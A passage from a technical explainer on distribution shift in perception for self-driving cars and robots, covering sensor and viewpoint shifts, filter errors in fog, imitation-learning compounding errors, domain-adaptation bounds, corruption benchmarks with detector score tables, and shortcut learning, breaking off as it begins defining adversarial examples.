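A model can fail even when the distribution has not changed, because its training set is finite and some inputs are rare. Hodge and colleagues illustrate this with a traffic-sign detector for European roads. A rare European sign, unlike a Chinese one, lies inside the detector's operating domain, the conditions in which it is approved to run, but the detector may have seen too few examples to learn it. The detector may also fail to learn a sign that has enough examples, because engineers chose the training settings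 that gave the best overall score.

Human intuition is a poor guide to which inputs are hard for a model. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, note that an earlier catalogue lists traffic jams as an anomaly, although the first self-driving systems sold by BMW and Daimler operate only in traffic jams. The paper defines a corner case as an example whose probability under the training data is close to zero, so fog stops being a corner case once the training set contains enough of it.

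A model can also perform well in a world that differs from its training data. *TerraZero* (2026) describes a driving policy trained in simulation on maps of US cities, where traffic keeps right. On maps of Singapore, where traffic keeps left, it scored 0.747 for realism, against 0.748 for a policy whose training had included Singapore. It had apparently learned to follow the lanes rather than to keep right. The test used digital maps, so it doesn't show that a camera-based detector would transfer equally well.

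How competent a model needs to be depends on its use. In Sinha and colleagues' drone example, missing a distant bird of an unfamiliar species matters less than missing a nearby tree.

### Shifts that reach real sensors

Degraded signals are the most familiar case. Fog, glare and darkness affect what reaches the sensor, and the sensor itself can fail. *One Ontology to Rule Them All* (2022), a catalogue of corner cases, lists dead pixels, broken lenses, dirt and overexposure. Hodge and colleagues add mountings that wear and vibrate, and a software module that assumes Celsius when the rest of the system uses Fahrenheit.

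Objects, as well as scenery, differ from place to place. *Train in Germany, Test in The USA* (2020) finds that differences in car size explain most of the accuracy that detectors lose between regions. A sensor captures a car from only one side, so the network has to estimate the hidden dimension based on the cars in its training data. A network trained in Germany is unlikely to estimate correctly the length of an American pickup that measures 5.3 metres.

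Road rules can change while the scene looks the same. Turning right on red, for example, is generally legal in China and the United States and illegal in Japan, Singapore and the United Kingdom. *GeoDrive-Bench* (Ma, Xiao and Jiang, 2026) tested nine vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on 5,053 questions about driving in six countries. The questions did not name the country, so the models had to infer it from signs and licence plates. In the error analysis, most mistakes came from not knowing the local rule rather than from misreading the scene, so a perfect list of the objects in the scene would not have prevented them.

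A new vehicle usually means new camera positions, and the geometry that a network has learned may no longer apply. Kuang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *CoIn3D*, explain why. Besides focal length, the height of the camera matters. On flat ground, a point that appears at an angle θ below the horizon is at a distance of

z = H / tan θ

where H is the camera's height. At 5 degrees below the horizon, that is 17 metres for a camera mounted at 1.5 metres and 29 metres for one at 2.5 metres, as on a truck. BEVFusion's learned depth probabilities can therefore be wrong for a new camera, even though the network receives the camera's position.

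*Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception* (Bader, Eberhardt et al., 2026) isolated this effect by replaying identical simulated traffic for 14 different camera arrangements. When the field of view changed, three of the four detectors tested, including a camera-only BEVFusion, failed almost completely. The detectors were small versions that scored poorly even on the cameras they were trained on, so production systems may be less fragile.

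New kinds of object, such as an unfamiliar animal, cause the same problem as the mattress on the road, because the detector has no class for them.

Familiar objects can also appear in unfamiliar contexts. Schmidt and colleagues distinguish a known object in an unusual place from known objects in an unusual quantity. The 2022 catalogue gives the example of people pictured on a billboard. Sinha and colleagues describe a household robot that has learned to recognise cookware partly from the kitchen background and then fails to recognise a pan on a sofa. The pan on the sofa would be an ordinary input to a model that ignores the background.

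Some shifts are slow. A camera mounting loosens over months, or new vehicle models gradually replace old ones, and no single day's images look unusual.

An attacker can also cause a shift deliberately, for example by altering an input so that the network produces a wrong output. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* classifies this as covariate shift because the correct label stays the same. Because the attacker chooses inputs for their effect on the model, the model's average failure rate under natural conditions does not predict how often it will fail under attack.

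Datasets can also differ in how they are labelled. Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença (2026), in *Generalization Under Scrutiny*, point out that annotators follow different rules on how tightly to draw boxes and how finely to divide classes. When a detector is less accurate on a new dataset, part of the drop may therefore come from differences in the labelling rules rather than in the streets.

### A filter with an outdated sensor model

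Suppose fog cuts the pedestrian detector's hit rate from 0.95 to 0.40 and leaves the false-alarm rate at 0.02, but the Bayes filter still uses 0.95. When the detector reports no pedestrian, the filter multiplies the odds of a pedestrian by 0.05/0.98, or about 0.05. The correct factor is 0.60/0.98, or about 0.61. Each frame without a detection therefore makes the odds too low by another factor of 12. The table starts from the usual prior of 0.01 and treats frames as independent.

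| Frames without a detection | Filter's belief | Correct belief | Odds too low by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.0005 | 0.006 | 12 |
| 2 | 0.00003 | 0.004 | 144 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.002 | 1,728 |

The filter treats every frame without a detection as strong evidence that the lane is empty, so it becomes more confident with each one, even though the lane may be occupied. Like the Kalman filter whose variance setting stayed at 1 in fog, it has no check on whether its sensor model is still correct.

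Occasional detections may not correct the error. Suppose a pedestrian is in the lane for ten frames and the detector detects them in four, as expected from its hit rate in fog. The belief that a pedestrian is present rises from 0.01 to 0.99 with the correct rates, but falls to 0.0009 with the old ones, because the six frames without a detection outweigh the four with one. If the true hit rate is below about 0.44, the belief computed with the old rates tends towards zero as frames accumulate, even though the pedestrian is there.

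The prediction step reduces this error. If the filter allows for people entering and leaving the lane at the rates used earlier (0.001 and 0.02 per frame), three frames without a detection make its odds that someone is in the lane too low by a factor of about 60 instead of 1,700.

A better remedy is to include visibility in the state, with one hit rate for clear air and another for fog. If the filter gives fog a prior probability of 0.1, then after the four detections and six frames without one, it assigns a probability of about 0.89 to a pedestrian being present, because that pattern would be very unlikely in clear air with or without a pedestrian. But this works only for conditions that an engineer has thought of and measured.

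The confidence intervals that Scarbro and Mangal use account only for the small number of test images, so they don't solve the problem by themselves. The interval for the clear-weather hit rate, for example, is 0.91 to 0.98, far above 0.40. A shield (a check that blocks unsafe actions) built on such intervals keeps its guarantee only if the true rates lie inside them.

The same fog can be a different type of shift for different components. It is usually classed as covariate shift for the detector, whose input is the image. For the filter, whose only input is "detection" or "no detection", fog resembles concept shift because it raises the correct probability of a pedestrian given "no detection" from 0.0005 to 0.006.

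Fog can also last for a whole trip. Sinha and colleagues point out that engineers usually train a perception model on shuffled images from many trips and kinds of weather, but a single trip often has only one kind. An error rate averaged over all weather can look acceptable even if most of the errors happen on the same few trips.

### Shift caused by the agent's own actions

A machine's actions affect what its sensors record next, so its mistakes can take it into situations that are missing from the training data. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) analyses this for policies that learn by copying an expert. Suppose a policy differs from the expert with probability ε per step on the states the expert visits. If its mistakes did not change which states it visited, it would make about Tε mistakes in T steps.

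But after its first mistake, the policy may reach a state where the expert has never been. Its training gives no guarantee there, so in the worst case it also gets all the remaining steps wrong. A first mistake can happen at any of T steps, with probability of at most about ε each time, and can cost up to T. If J is the expected total cost, with a cost between 0 and 1 per step, then

J(policy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

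For ε = 0.001 and T = 100, which is ten seconds at ten decisions a second, Tε is 0.1 and T²ε is 10. Ross and colleagues note that the extra cost does grow with T² in some problems. On an ordinary road, many small steering errors are easy to correct, so the growth can be much slower. If the policy's mistake rate is ε on the states it reaches itself, the extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most one mistake can add if the expert takes over afterwards. When the expert can recover within a few steps, u stays small however long the drive is.

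This result suggests collecting training data from the states that the learner reaches. In Ross and colleagues' method, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), the learner drives, the expert supplies the right action for each state the learner reaches, and the learner retrains on all the data collected so far. In their tests on two video games, one a racing game, DAgger outperformed earlier methods.

The argument is about policies, but Sinha and colleagues say a robot's own behaviour can shift the inputs of any learned module. Suppose a detector is trained on recordings from the cars of careful drivers, who brake early for pedestrians. A car that brakes late gets closer to a pedestrian than those drivers did, so its camera may record views that are rare in the training data. A missed detection can cause late braking, which makes further misses more likely.

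Scarbro and Mangal distinguish a change in how often each state occurs, which a new driving policy can cause, from a change in the sensor model. This distinction holds only if the states are detailed enough. A hit rate for "pedestrian in the lane" is an average over the distances in the test data, so a policy that brings the car closer to people can change it even in perfect weather.

### Importance weighting

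With covariate shift, engineers can estimate a model's error in new conditions from old labelled data. They give each training example the weight

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_train(x)

Suppose 90 percent of the training images show daytime and 10 percent show night, but the car will do half its driving at night. Each day image gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each night image a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. If the detector is wrong on 2 percent of day images and 20 percent of night images, its average error is 3.8 percent on the training mix and 11 percent after weighting. Developers can also apply the same weights to the loss during training.

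The method assumes that p(y | x) has not changed, so it fails under concept shift. It also needs training examples of every kind of input that will occur. If the training set has no foggy images, there are none to weight. If it has only a few, their huge weights dominate the estimate and make it unreliable. The method also requires estimating the ratio w(x), which is difficult for camera images with hundreds of thousands of pixels.

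### The Ben-David bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, do not need the labelling rule to stay exactly the same. They bound the error of a classifier h in a target domain T, such as fog, using its error in a source domain S, such as clear weather:

error_T(h) ≤ error_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

Here d measures how different the inputs in the two domains are, based on how often pairs of classifiers that the learning method could produce disagree about them. Each pair has a disagreement rate in clear weather and another in fog, and ½d is the largest difference between these two rates for any pair. If some pair disagrees on 1 percent of clear images and 31 percent of foggy ones, ½d is at least 0.30. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of clear-weather error and fog error that any single classifier in the class can achieve.

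The proof compares h with the classifier that achieves λ. If both do well in clear weather, they mostly agree there. Their rate of disagreement can be at most ½d higher in fog, so h cannot do much worse in fog than that classifier.

Engineers can estimate d from unlabelled images, but they need labels from the target domain to estimate λ. The bound is useful only if λ is small, meaning that one classifier could do well in both domains. Even then, a large neural network can fit so many patterns that two versions of it might agree on nearly every clear image and disagree on nearly every foggy one. In that case ½d is close to 1, and the bound allows an error of 100 percent.

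The theorem also assumes independent samples and yes-or-no classification, and object detection fits neither assumption well. Deshmukh and colleagues explain that a detector outputs a set of boxes and that mAP depends on how those boxes rank against each other, so mAP is not a sum of separate errors. Many detectors also choose candidate regions before classifying them, so if a shift causes the first stage to miss a pedestrian, the second stage cannot classify that pedestrian. Deshmukh and colleagues conclude that detection needs new bounds of its own.

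## How much accuracy is lost when conditions change?

Because the theoretical bounds fit object detectors poorly, researchers measure the loss of accuracy directly. They score a model on data like its training data, change one condition and score it again. The result depends heavily on which condition they change. Some detectors lose almost no accuracy in simulated rain, while a robot policy that completes 94 percent of its tasks can drop to 16 percent when researchers move the camera.

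### How a corruption benchmark works

A corruption benchmark adds simulated fog, snow, blur or sensor faults to a labelled test set at several severities, then tests a model trained on uncorrupted data. The objects stay where they were, so the original labels still apply. Because the scenes are identical, any change in the score comes from the corruption rather than from a different city or camera.

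Testing models on deliberately corrupted inputs became standard with ImageNet-C, a benchmark for image classifiers (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). It has 15 corruptions at five severities each. *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* (Dong, Kang and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to the detectors used in driving, with 27 corruptions of camera images, lidar scans or both. Besides weather, these include sensor noise, fast-moving objects, distorted object shapes, and cameras and lidars that have slipped out of alignment. Robo3D and RoboBEV, also from 2023, are similar benchmarks for lidar models and for bird's-eye-view camera models. The method is still used in *DRIVE-C* (Aher, 2026), which applies 12 camera corruptions to ten driving clips from Michigan.

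Dong and colleagues simulate fog, rain and snow in lidar data with physical models of how particles in the air weaken and scatter the laser light. For strong sunlight, they add random errors to the lidar points that lie in the direction of the sun. They simulate these conditions in camera images by applying image effects. A misaligned sensor is easier to imitate, by adding small errors to the numbers that describe where the camera sits relative to the lidar.

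They summarise a detector's robustness as its average score over all corruptions c in the set C and all five severities s:

mAP_cor = (1 / |C|) Σ_c (1/5) Σ_s mAP(c, s)

The relative loss is (mAP_clean − mAP_cor) / mAP_clean, where mAP is mean average precision and mAP_cor is its average over the corruptions. BEVFusion scores 68.5 on clean data and 61.0 on corrupted data, a relative loss of 11 percent. BEVFormer, which uses only cameras, falls from 41.7 to 22.8, a loss of 45 percent. The score for each corruption is averaged over severity levels, so a single figure for fog combines results for thin and dense fog. Each benchmark's designers define their own severity levels, so severity 3 in one benchmark may not match severity 3 in another.

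### Ten detectors in simulated weather

Zhao and colleagues published a newer comparison together with SARFusion. The table gives all of it, in mAP on the nuScenes validation set.

| Detector | Sensors | Clean | Snow | Rain | Fog | Strong sunlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D (2021) | Cameras | 23.9 | 2.0 | 13.0 | 13.5 | 17.2 |
| DETR3D (2021) | Cameras | 34.7 | 5.1 | 20.4 | 27.9 | 34.7 |
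| PointPillars (2018) | Lidar | 27.7 | 27.6 | 27.7 | 24.5 | 23.7 |
| CenterPoint (2020) | Lidar | 59.3 | 55.9 | 56.1 | 43.8 | 54.2 |
| FUTR3D (2022) | Both | 64.2 | 52.7 | 58.4 | 53.2 | 57.7 |
| TransFusion (2022) | Both | 66.4 | 63.3 | 65.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |
| BEVFusion (2022) | Both | 68.5 | 62.8 | 66.1 | 54.1 | 64.4 |
| DeepInteraction (2022) | Both | 69.9 | 62.3 | 66.5 | 54.8 | 64.9 |
| CMT (2023) | Both | 70.3 | 63.5 | 62.6 | 61.4 | 66.3 |
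| SARFusion (2026) | Both | 71.1 | 64.8 | 69.7 | 69.2 | 68.3 |

The camera-only detectors nearly stop working in snow, where FCOS3D's score falls from 23.9 to 2.0. Most of the detectors that use lidar lose the most accuracy in fog. BEVFusion loses 14.4 points, about a fifth of its score, and CenterPoint loses about a quarter.

A detector can lose little accuracy when conditions change and still perform poorly. PointPillars loses almost no accuracy in snow, but its score on clean data is far below CenterPoint's score in fog.

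SARFusion loses only 1.9 points in fog. It has three decoders: one for camera features, one for lidar features and one for both. A small network summarises the whole scene, and during training it learns to match this summary to a text description of the conditions. For each candidate object, a router uses the summary and the sensor features near that object to pick a decoder. In clean scenes it mostly picks the decoder that uses both sensors.

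However, SARFusion's 7.8-point lead over CMT in fog is hard to attribute to this design. Zhao and colleagues deliberately degraded or removed sensor data during training so that the router would learn which sensor to rely on. They tested the parts of the design separately only on clean data, where the router and scene summary together add 0.4 points to an ordinary combined decoder. Without the same test in fog, it is unclear how much of the lead comes from the routing and how much from training on degraded or missing data.

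The comparison is also older than its date suggests. Nine of the ten detectors are from 2023 or earlier, and seven of the rows match, after rounding, the scores Dong and colleagues reported in 2023. It shows how research models of that period fared, and the detectors in today's commercial cars may do better or worse.

Some of the 27 corruptions reduce accuracy more than weather does. A lidar takes a fraction of a second to complete a scan, and the car moves in the meantime, so software uses the car's estimated motion to shift the points to where they would have been if the car had stood still. When Dong and colleagues added small errors to that estimate, BEVFusion fell from 68.5 to 27.6 and CenterPoint from 59.3 to 11.0. Cutting away part of the lidar's field of view reduced BEVFusion to 27.2, although all six cameras still worked. BEVFormer, which uses only cameras, scores 41.7, so BEVFusion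 was making poor use of its images.

### From cars to robot dogs and drones

Moving a detector to another machine changes the data in a way that noise filters can't reproduce. *Perspective-Invariant 3D Object Detection* (2025) introduced Pi3DET, a set of 51,545 lidar frames recorded from a car, a four-legged robot and a drone. For the benchmark, 18 detectors were trained on the car recordings and tested on recordings from all three machines. A predicted box counts as correct only if its overlap with a labelled box (the volume they share divided by the total volume they cover) is at least 70 percent. The table shows average precision for four of the detectors.

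| Detector, trained on car data | Car | Robot dog | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| PV-RCNN | 56.6 | 22.9 | 39.7 |
| PointPillars | 44.3 | 14.5 | 27.0 |
| CenterPoint | 42.1 | 14.7 | 29.3 |
| IA-SSD | 34.9 | 24.9 | 35.8 |

The recordings differ in tilt and viewpoint. A car tilts by less than 5 degrees, while the robot dog and the drone pitch and roll by up to 20. The dog's lidar sits low, so most of the points it records are above it, while the drone records everything from above.

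PV-RCNN's errors on the drone are mostly vertical. When only the overlap seen from above counts, it scores 60.1 on the drone and 63.3 on the car. By the same measure it scores only 45.2 on the dog, so there it also misplaces objects horizontally or misses them.

Only part of the fall from 56.6 to 22.9 comes from the unfamiliar viewpoint. In a separate experiment in the same paper, PV-RCNN scored 26.8 on the dog after training on cars and 40.2 after training on the dog's own recordings, which was still much lower than its score on the car. The dog's scenes may be harder, and there were fewer of them to train on.

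Accuracy can fall even further when the car carrying the sensors changes. A detector trained on nuScenes scored 17.9 on the cars in KITTI, an older dataset from Germany, while the same design trained on KITTI scored 73.5. Correcting for average object size raised the score only to 21.2, so the earlier finding that car size explains most of the loss between regions doesn't carry over well to this pair. The two datasets were also recorded with different lidars, which had 32 beams for nuScenes and 64 for KITTI.

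### How far away detection stops being reliable

Average precision combines near and far objects in one number, but a planner needs to know how early it will learn about an obstacle. Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Characteristics Distance*, propose a measure in metres. For each image they multiply the detector's confidence by the overlap between its box and the true one, which gives a quality score y between 0 and 1. They estimate the mean and spread of y at each distance x, and define

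PCD = the largest x at which P(y > y_min) > p_min

With both thresholds at 0.5, this is the greatest distance at which the quality score is more likely than not to exceed 0.5. Averaging over many pairs of thresholds gives one figure for each detector and condition.

The data come from a test track in Virginia, where roadside towers produce real falling water. A camera on a car recorded 1,231 images of a red sedan and a dummy pedestrian up to 250 metres away. The table gives the average reliable distance for detecting the sedan.

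| Detector | Clear day | Rainy day | Rainy night | Rainy night, streetlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | 105 m | 57 m | 4 m | 5 m |
| Grounding DINO | 93 m | 87 m | 30 m | 34 m |
| YOLOX | 73 m | 52 m | 24 m | 32 m |
| DyHead | 71 m | 66 m | 22 m | 37 m |
| GLIP | 60 m | 43 m | 37 m | 34 m |

The ranking of the detectors by range nearly reverses between a clear day and a rainy night. Deformable DETR drops from the longest range to by far the shortest, while GLIP rises from last to first. Jiang and colleagues did not record on a dry night, so their figures don't separate the effect of darkness from that of rain.

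The distances for the dummy pedestrian are much shorter, and the best detector reaches 27 metres on a clear day. A car at 50 km/h needs about 28 metres to stop, assuming one second to react and firm braking at 7 metres per second squared. But these general-purpose detectors had no extra training on road scenes, and the average includes very strict thresholds, so 27 metres is not the range of a commercial system.

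The experiment is also small. GLIP detected the pedestrian dummy from farther away on the rainy day (35 metres) than on the clear one (27 metres). With only one dummy on one road, this difference is more likely to be chance than a benefit of rain.

Reliable range can rank detectors differently from average precision. On the rainy night, DyHead has a higher average precision than GLIP (36 against 29, counting boxes with at least half overlap), but its reliable range is 16 metres shorter. DyHead's quality scores vary more from image to image, which average precision barely reflects.

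### Robot policies and moved cameras

Many of the newer robot policies never output an estimate of the state, so researchers count completed tasks instead. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles household objects on command. It varies the camera's position or field of view, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background textures, the image noise and the layout of the objects. The full test has 10,030 variants, according to *DIVA* (2026), and its rules allow training only on the standard demonstrations.

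π0 completed 94.2 percent of the original tasks. With changed lighting it completed 79.6 percent, and with a moved camera 15.8 percent. The first row of the table comes from Fei and colleagues and the others from *ΔWAM* (2026), which compares newer policies on the same test.

| Policy | Original | Camera moved | Arm starts elsewhere | Lighting changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 79.6 |
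| π0, rerun | 91.3 | 61.0 | 40.8 | 89.3 |
| X-VLA | 98.1 | 23.4 | 89.7 | 88.2 |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5 | 75.8 | 63.3 | 96.5 |
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 75.4 | 77.5 | 96.9 |

*Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) summarizes earlier benchmarks as showing that generalist robot policies are usually more sensitive to camera viewpoint and starting positions than to lighting and background. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which a policy loses 78.8 points when the camera moves but less than 2 points each for lighting, background and noise.

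A likely reason is that dimmer light is a covariate shift, while a moved camera is closer to a concept shift, at least for a policy that isn't told where the camera is. After the move, the same place in the image corresponds to a different spot on the table and requires a different arm movement.

A second camera on the robot's wrist helps because it moves with the arm, so its view of the gripper stays the same. When Fei and colleagues moved the main camera, OpenVLA-OFT completed 59.7 percent of tasks with a wrist camera and 16.8 percent without one. Three policies with wrist cameras still completed between 43 and 67 percent of tasks after the researchers blacked out the main camera.

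The two π0 rows are nominally for the same policy on the same test, but with a moved camera the policy completes 15.8 percent of tasks in one row and 61.0 percent in the other. It is therefore risky to read too much into one figure. Training details may matter as much as the design a paper promotes.

Results for lighting don't transfer between benchmarks either. Changed lighting doesn't lower π0.5's score in LIBERO-Plus, but it lowers the score from 78.4 to 49.6 percent in RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, a set of simulated two-armed tasks for which *ΔWAM* also reports results.

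New methods raise success rates when a camera has moved, but failures remain common. *ViewDreamer* (2026) reports that its method raises success from 24.6 to 44.1 percent when the camera is more than 30 degrees from its usual position. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) reports that, on physical robots, a baseline policy succeeded in 80 of 90 attempts with familiar camera positions. From an unfamiliar position, it failed all ten attempts to take a pair of headphones off a stand, while a policy trained to choose the same action from different views succeeded in four of ten.

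### Does accuracy on familiar data predict the rest?

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found that, for many shifts, models' accuracy on familiar data correlated strongly with their accuracy on unfamiliar data, whatever their architecture, amount of training data or length of training. The shifts they studied included new versions of standard image collections, satellite images and wildlife photographs. Every model may still lose accuracy on the new data, but the ranking stays much the same. If this held for fog, developers could choose a detector for foggy conditions by testing candidates in clear weather.

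Miller and colleagues also found exceptions, with a weaker correlation for some artificial corruptions of small images and for a collection of tissue slides. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who review later research in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, note that the correlation also depends on what a model was pretrained on and on which dataset serves as the familiar one. The choice of familiar dataset matters more as training sets grow, because no single test set represents the familiar data of a model trained on billions of web images.

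Dong and colleagues report that driving detectors with higher accuracy on clean data are generally more robust to corruptions. In the weather table above, the correlation between clean and fog scores is 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. Much of that correlation comes from the wide gap between the weakest and strongest detectors. Among the six detectors that combine cameras and lidar, it is 0.72.

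Across the 18 detectors in Pi3DET, the correlation between the car and robot-dog scores is only 0.42. IA-SSD scores third-lowest on the car and highest on the robot dog. It works directly on laser points instead of sorting them into a grid, and the other detectors that do this also score comparatively well on the robot dog. The reversal between day and night on the Virginia track is another exception.

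Robot policies' scores on standard benchmarks are also too close together to predict how the policies will perform when conditions change. UniVLA completes 95.2 percent of the original LIBERO tasks and π0.5 completes 96.9 percent, but *ΔWAM* reports that they complete 1.8 and 75.4 percent when the camera is moved. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) attributes scores above 90 percent largely to memorised movements. The *LIBERO-MOR* benchmark (2026) therefore measures how far each policy's results change from its own score on the unmodified tasks.

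Accuracy on clean data is a reasonable first guide when the shift is mild and the candidate models differ a lot, but a poor one for choosing among good models or when the geometry of the scene changes.

### What the benchmarks miss

Dong and colleagues acknowledge that simulated weather differs from real weather, although they found their results consistent with recordings made in real bad weather. One difference is that real conditions come in combinations, while most benchmarks apply one corruption at a time. A rainy night, for example, brings darkness, reflections and drops on the lens at once.

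The measured effect of rain also depends on the dataset. Simulated rain leaves PointPillars' score at 27.7 on nuScenes but cuts it from 78.4 to 36.2 on KITTI. Dong and colleagues think detectors trained on nuScenes lose less accuracy because its recordings include real rain. The two benchmarks also score boxes differently, and KITTI's overlap rule penalizes small position errors more.

Dong and colleagues point out that existing datasets of real bad weather come from different cities, vehicles and sensors than the clear-weather data, so a lower score may have little to do with the weather. Tests on a track avoid this problem by changing only the conditions, but they cover very few objects and one stretch of road.

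Wei and colleagues tested how well simulated corruptions predict real failures in 44 image classifiers. They ranked images by how poorly a classifier performed on corrupted versions of them, then tested the classifiers on photographs of the same images taken from screens and paper prints. The riskiest fifth of the images accounted for 67 percent of the failures on mildly degraded screen photographs and 45 percent of those on prints. A random fifth would account for about 20 percent, so the simulations help predict failures. But a tester who checked only the riskiest fifth would still miss a third of the failures on the screen photographs and more than half of those on prints.

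The fall in average accuracy can also understate how many images the classifier newly gets wrong. Wei and colleagues point out that this fall equals the share of images that change from right to wrong minus the share that change from wrong to right. If 10 percent of all images change from right to wrong and 6 percent change from wrong to right, accuracy falls by only 4 percentage points.

For detectors, mAP also averages over classes. SARFusion's loss of 1.9 points in fog could come from slightly worse results on all ten nuScenes classes, or from average precision for pedestrians falling from 80 to 61 with the other nine classes unchanged. Zhao and colleagues do not report the fog score by class.

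## Why do networks misread unfamiliar scenes, and does more data cure it?

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower the loss on the training set, but nothing in that procedure makes the network rely on the features that define a pedestrian. If most pedestrians in the recordings are on pavements and crossings, those surroundings help predict the label, and the network will probably use them. Such a cue, which predicts the label in training but does not define it, is called a *shortcut*. A network that relies on a shortcut scores well on test images with the same pattern, but may miss a person walking along a motorway.

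Context is also useful evidence. A blurred upright shape is more likely to be a person on a crossing than on a roof, and a Bayes filter would account for this in its prior. A network relies too much on context when the surroundings change its output even though the object is in plain view.

### Objects without their usual neighbours

Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, tested whether current models still depend too much on context. They used COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs with 80 labelled classes, and ranked every pair of classes by how often the two appear in the same training image. Their score is normalised pointwise mutual information:

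NPMI(a, b) = log[ p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b)) ] / (−log p(a, b))

Here p(a) is the share of images that contain class a, and p(a, b) is the share that contain both a and b. The score is 1 for classes that always appear together, 0 for classes that appear together as often as chance predicts, and −1 for classes that never appear together. If one class is in 1 percent of images and another is in 2 percent, chance predicts that 0.02 percent of images will contain both. If 0.2 percent actually contain both, the score is 0.37, and if 0.002 percent do, it is −0.21. In COCO, toasters and microwaves are a typical pair, toasters and cars are an atypical one, and toasters and giraffes never appear together.

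For each class, the 20% of its partners with the highest scores count as typical, and the 20% with the lowest count as atypical. The typical test set for toasters contains photographs with a toaster, at least one typical partner and no atypical ones. The atypical set contains photographs with a toaster, at least one atypical partner and no typical ones. The table shows how many points lower the models score on the atypical sets.

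| Model | How it works | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| Co-DINO, large encoder | Detector with fixed classes | 5.4 |
| Grounding DINO | Detector that takes class names as text | 6.3 |
| DINOv3 | Self-supervised encoder with a simple classifier | 8.6 |
| Co-DINO, small encoder | Detector with fixed classes | 9.5 |
| CLIP | Matches images with captions | 9.5 |
| OpenCLIP | Matches images with captions | 11.0 |

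Gairola and colleagues also found a gap in a fifth family, language models that accept images. The accuracy measure varies by family, so small differences between rows mean little.

Photographs with odd combinations might be harder for other reasons, and part of the gap depends on how the pairs are ranked. When the researchers ranked them using a different image collection, Objects365, the gaps shrank by 0.5 to 3.9 points, but none disappeared.

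STRANGE-Bench, a set of 5,523 artificial scenes, provides a more controlled test. Each scene has a main object and up to five partners, either all typical or all atypical. A program picks the object classes by their scores, and a small language model usually arranges them and writes a caption. Stable Diffusion 3.5 generates an image from the caption. Another network, SAM3, then looks for each intended object and draws a box around it. Further checks remove scenes with unintended objects, leaving 44.6 percent of the rendered scenes.

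With no accompanying objects in the scene, a DINOv3 classifier fine-tuned on COCO had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 91.3 in typical surroundings and 92.0 in atypical ones. With four accompanying objects, it scored 88.6 in typical scenes and 48.0 in atypical ones. Poor rendering does not seem to explain this drop, since people could still identify the objects on an early version of the benchmark. They named the main object in 98.3 percent of scenes where it was alone and 97.3 percent of scenes where it appeared with objects that never accompany it in COCO. Between the same two kinds of scene, the classifier fell from 98 to 67 percent.

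The filtering may make the benchmark too easy, because it keeps a scene only if SAM3 can find every object in it. Grounding DINO also helped choose the scenes, which may be one reason its average gap on the benchmark is only 2.4 points.

### Equal scores, different networks

Many settings of a network's weights usually fit the training data equally well, which is called *underspecification*. The random starting weights and the order of the examples influence which setting training reaches. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), Alexander D'Amour and colleagues trained networks that differed only in their random starting point. The networks had nearly the same score on the standard test but differed much more on stress tests such as corrupted images. Two pedestrian detectors might be equally accurate on an ordinary test set even though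 one relies mainly on body shape and the other partly on pavements, and their scores would not reveal the difference.

Design choices can matter more than random starting points. *Align or Fail* (2026) covers a system that outlines every region of an image and names each one by comparing its features with text. Nguyen, Zendel and colleagues trained versions with different encoders on COCO and tested them on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes. They scored each version by panoptic quality, which combines the accuracy of outlines and names on a scale from 0 to 100.

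| Encoder | COCO | Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 54.8 | 41.8 |
| DINOv3 | 57.0 | 19.2 |

A developer who chose by the COCO score would have picked the version that performed less than half as well on streets. A simple classifier trained on the DINOv3 features recovered much of the lost accuracy, so the features still contained much of the necessary information, but the fixed component that compares features with text could not use it reliably on new scenes. Adjusting the encoder with 2.7 million extra weights, trained only on COCO, recovered most of the lost accuracy.

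### Objects outside the label set

Many classifiers convert raw scores into probabilities with a function called softmax:

p(k) = exp(s_k) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

The probabilities always sum to 1 over the known classes. Suppose a classifier knows only vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, and a mattress on the road gets raw scores of 1.0, 0.2 and −0.5. The output is 0.60 for "vehicle", 0.27 for "pedestrian" and 0.13 for "cyclist". No answer available to the classifier means "something else". (Whether such probabilities can still serve as a warning is a matter for the next section.)

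A detector like CenterPoint can instead give the mattress a low score in every class's heatmap, so the planner receives no object. Training makes this more likely, because the loss pushes the heatmap towards zero wherever there is no labelled object of a known class. If mattresses appear in the recordings without labels, the detector learns to treat them as background.

Models that accept class names as text, such as CLIP, let engineers add "mattress" to the list after training. But someone still has to think of the word, and accuracy tends to fall for new words. Nguyen and colleagues tested three CLIP-based systems on ADE20K, a dataset with 150 classes, about a third of which share a name with a COCO class. All three systems did substantially worse on the rest. Those classes may also be harder to recognise, so the new words may not explain the whole difference.

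### Adversarial examples

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has changed slightly in order to make a network fail. In the standard formulation, the attacker looks for a change δ that makes the loss L as large as possible while keeping every part of the change small:

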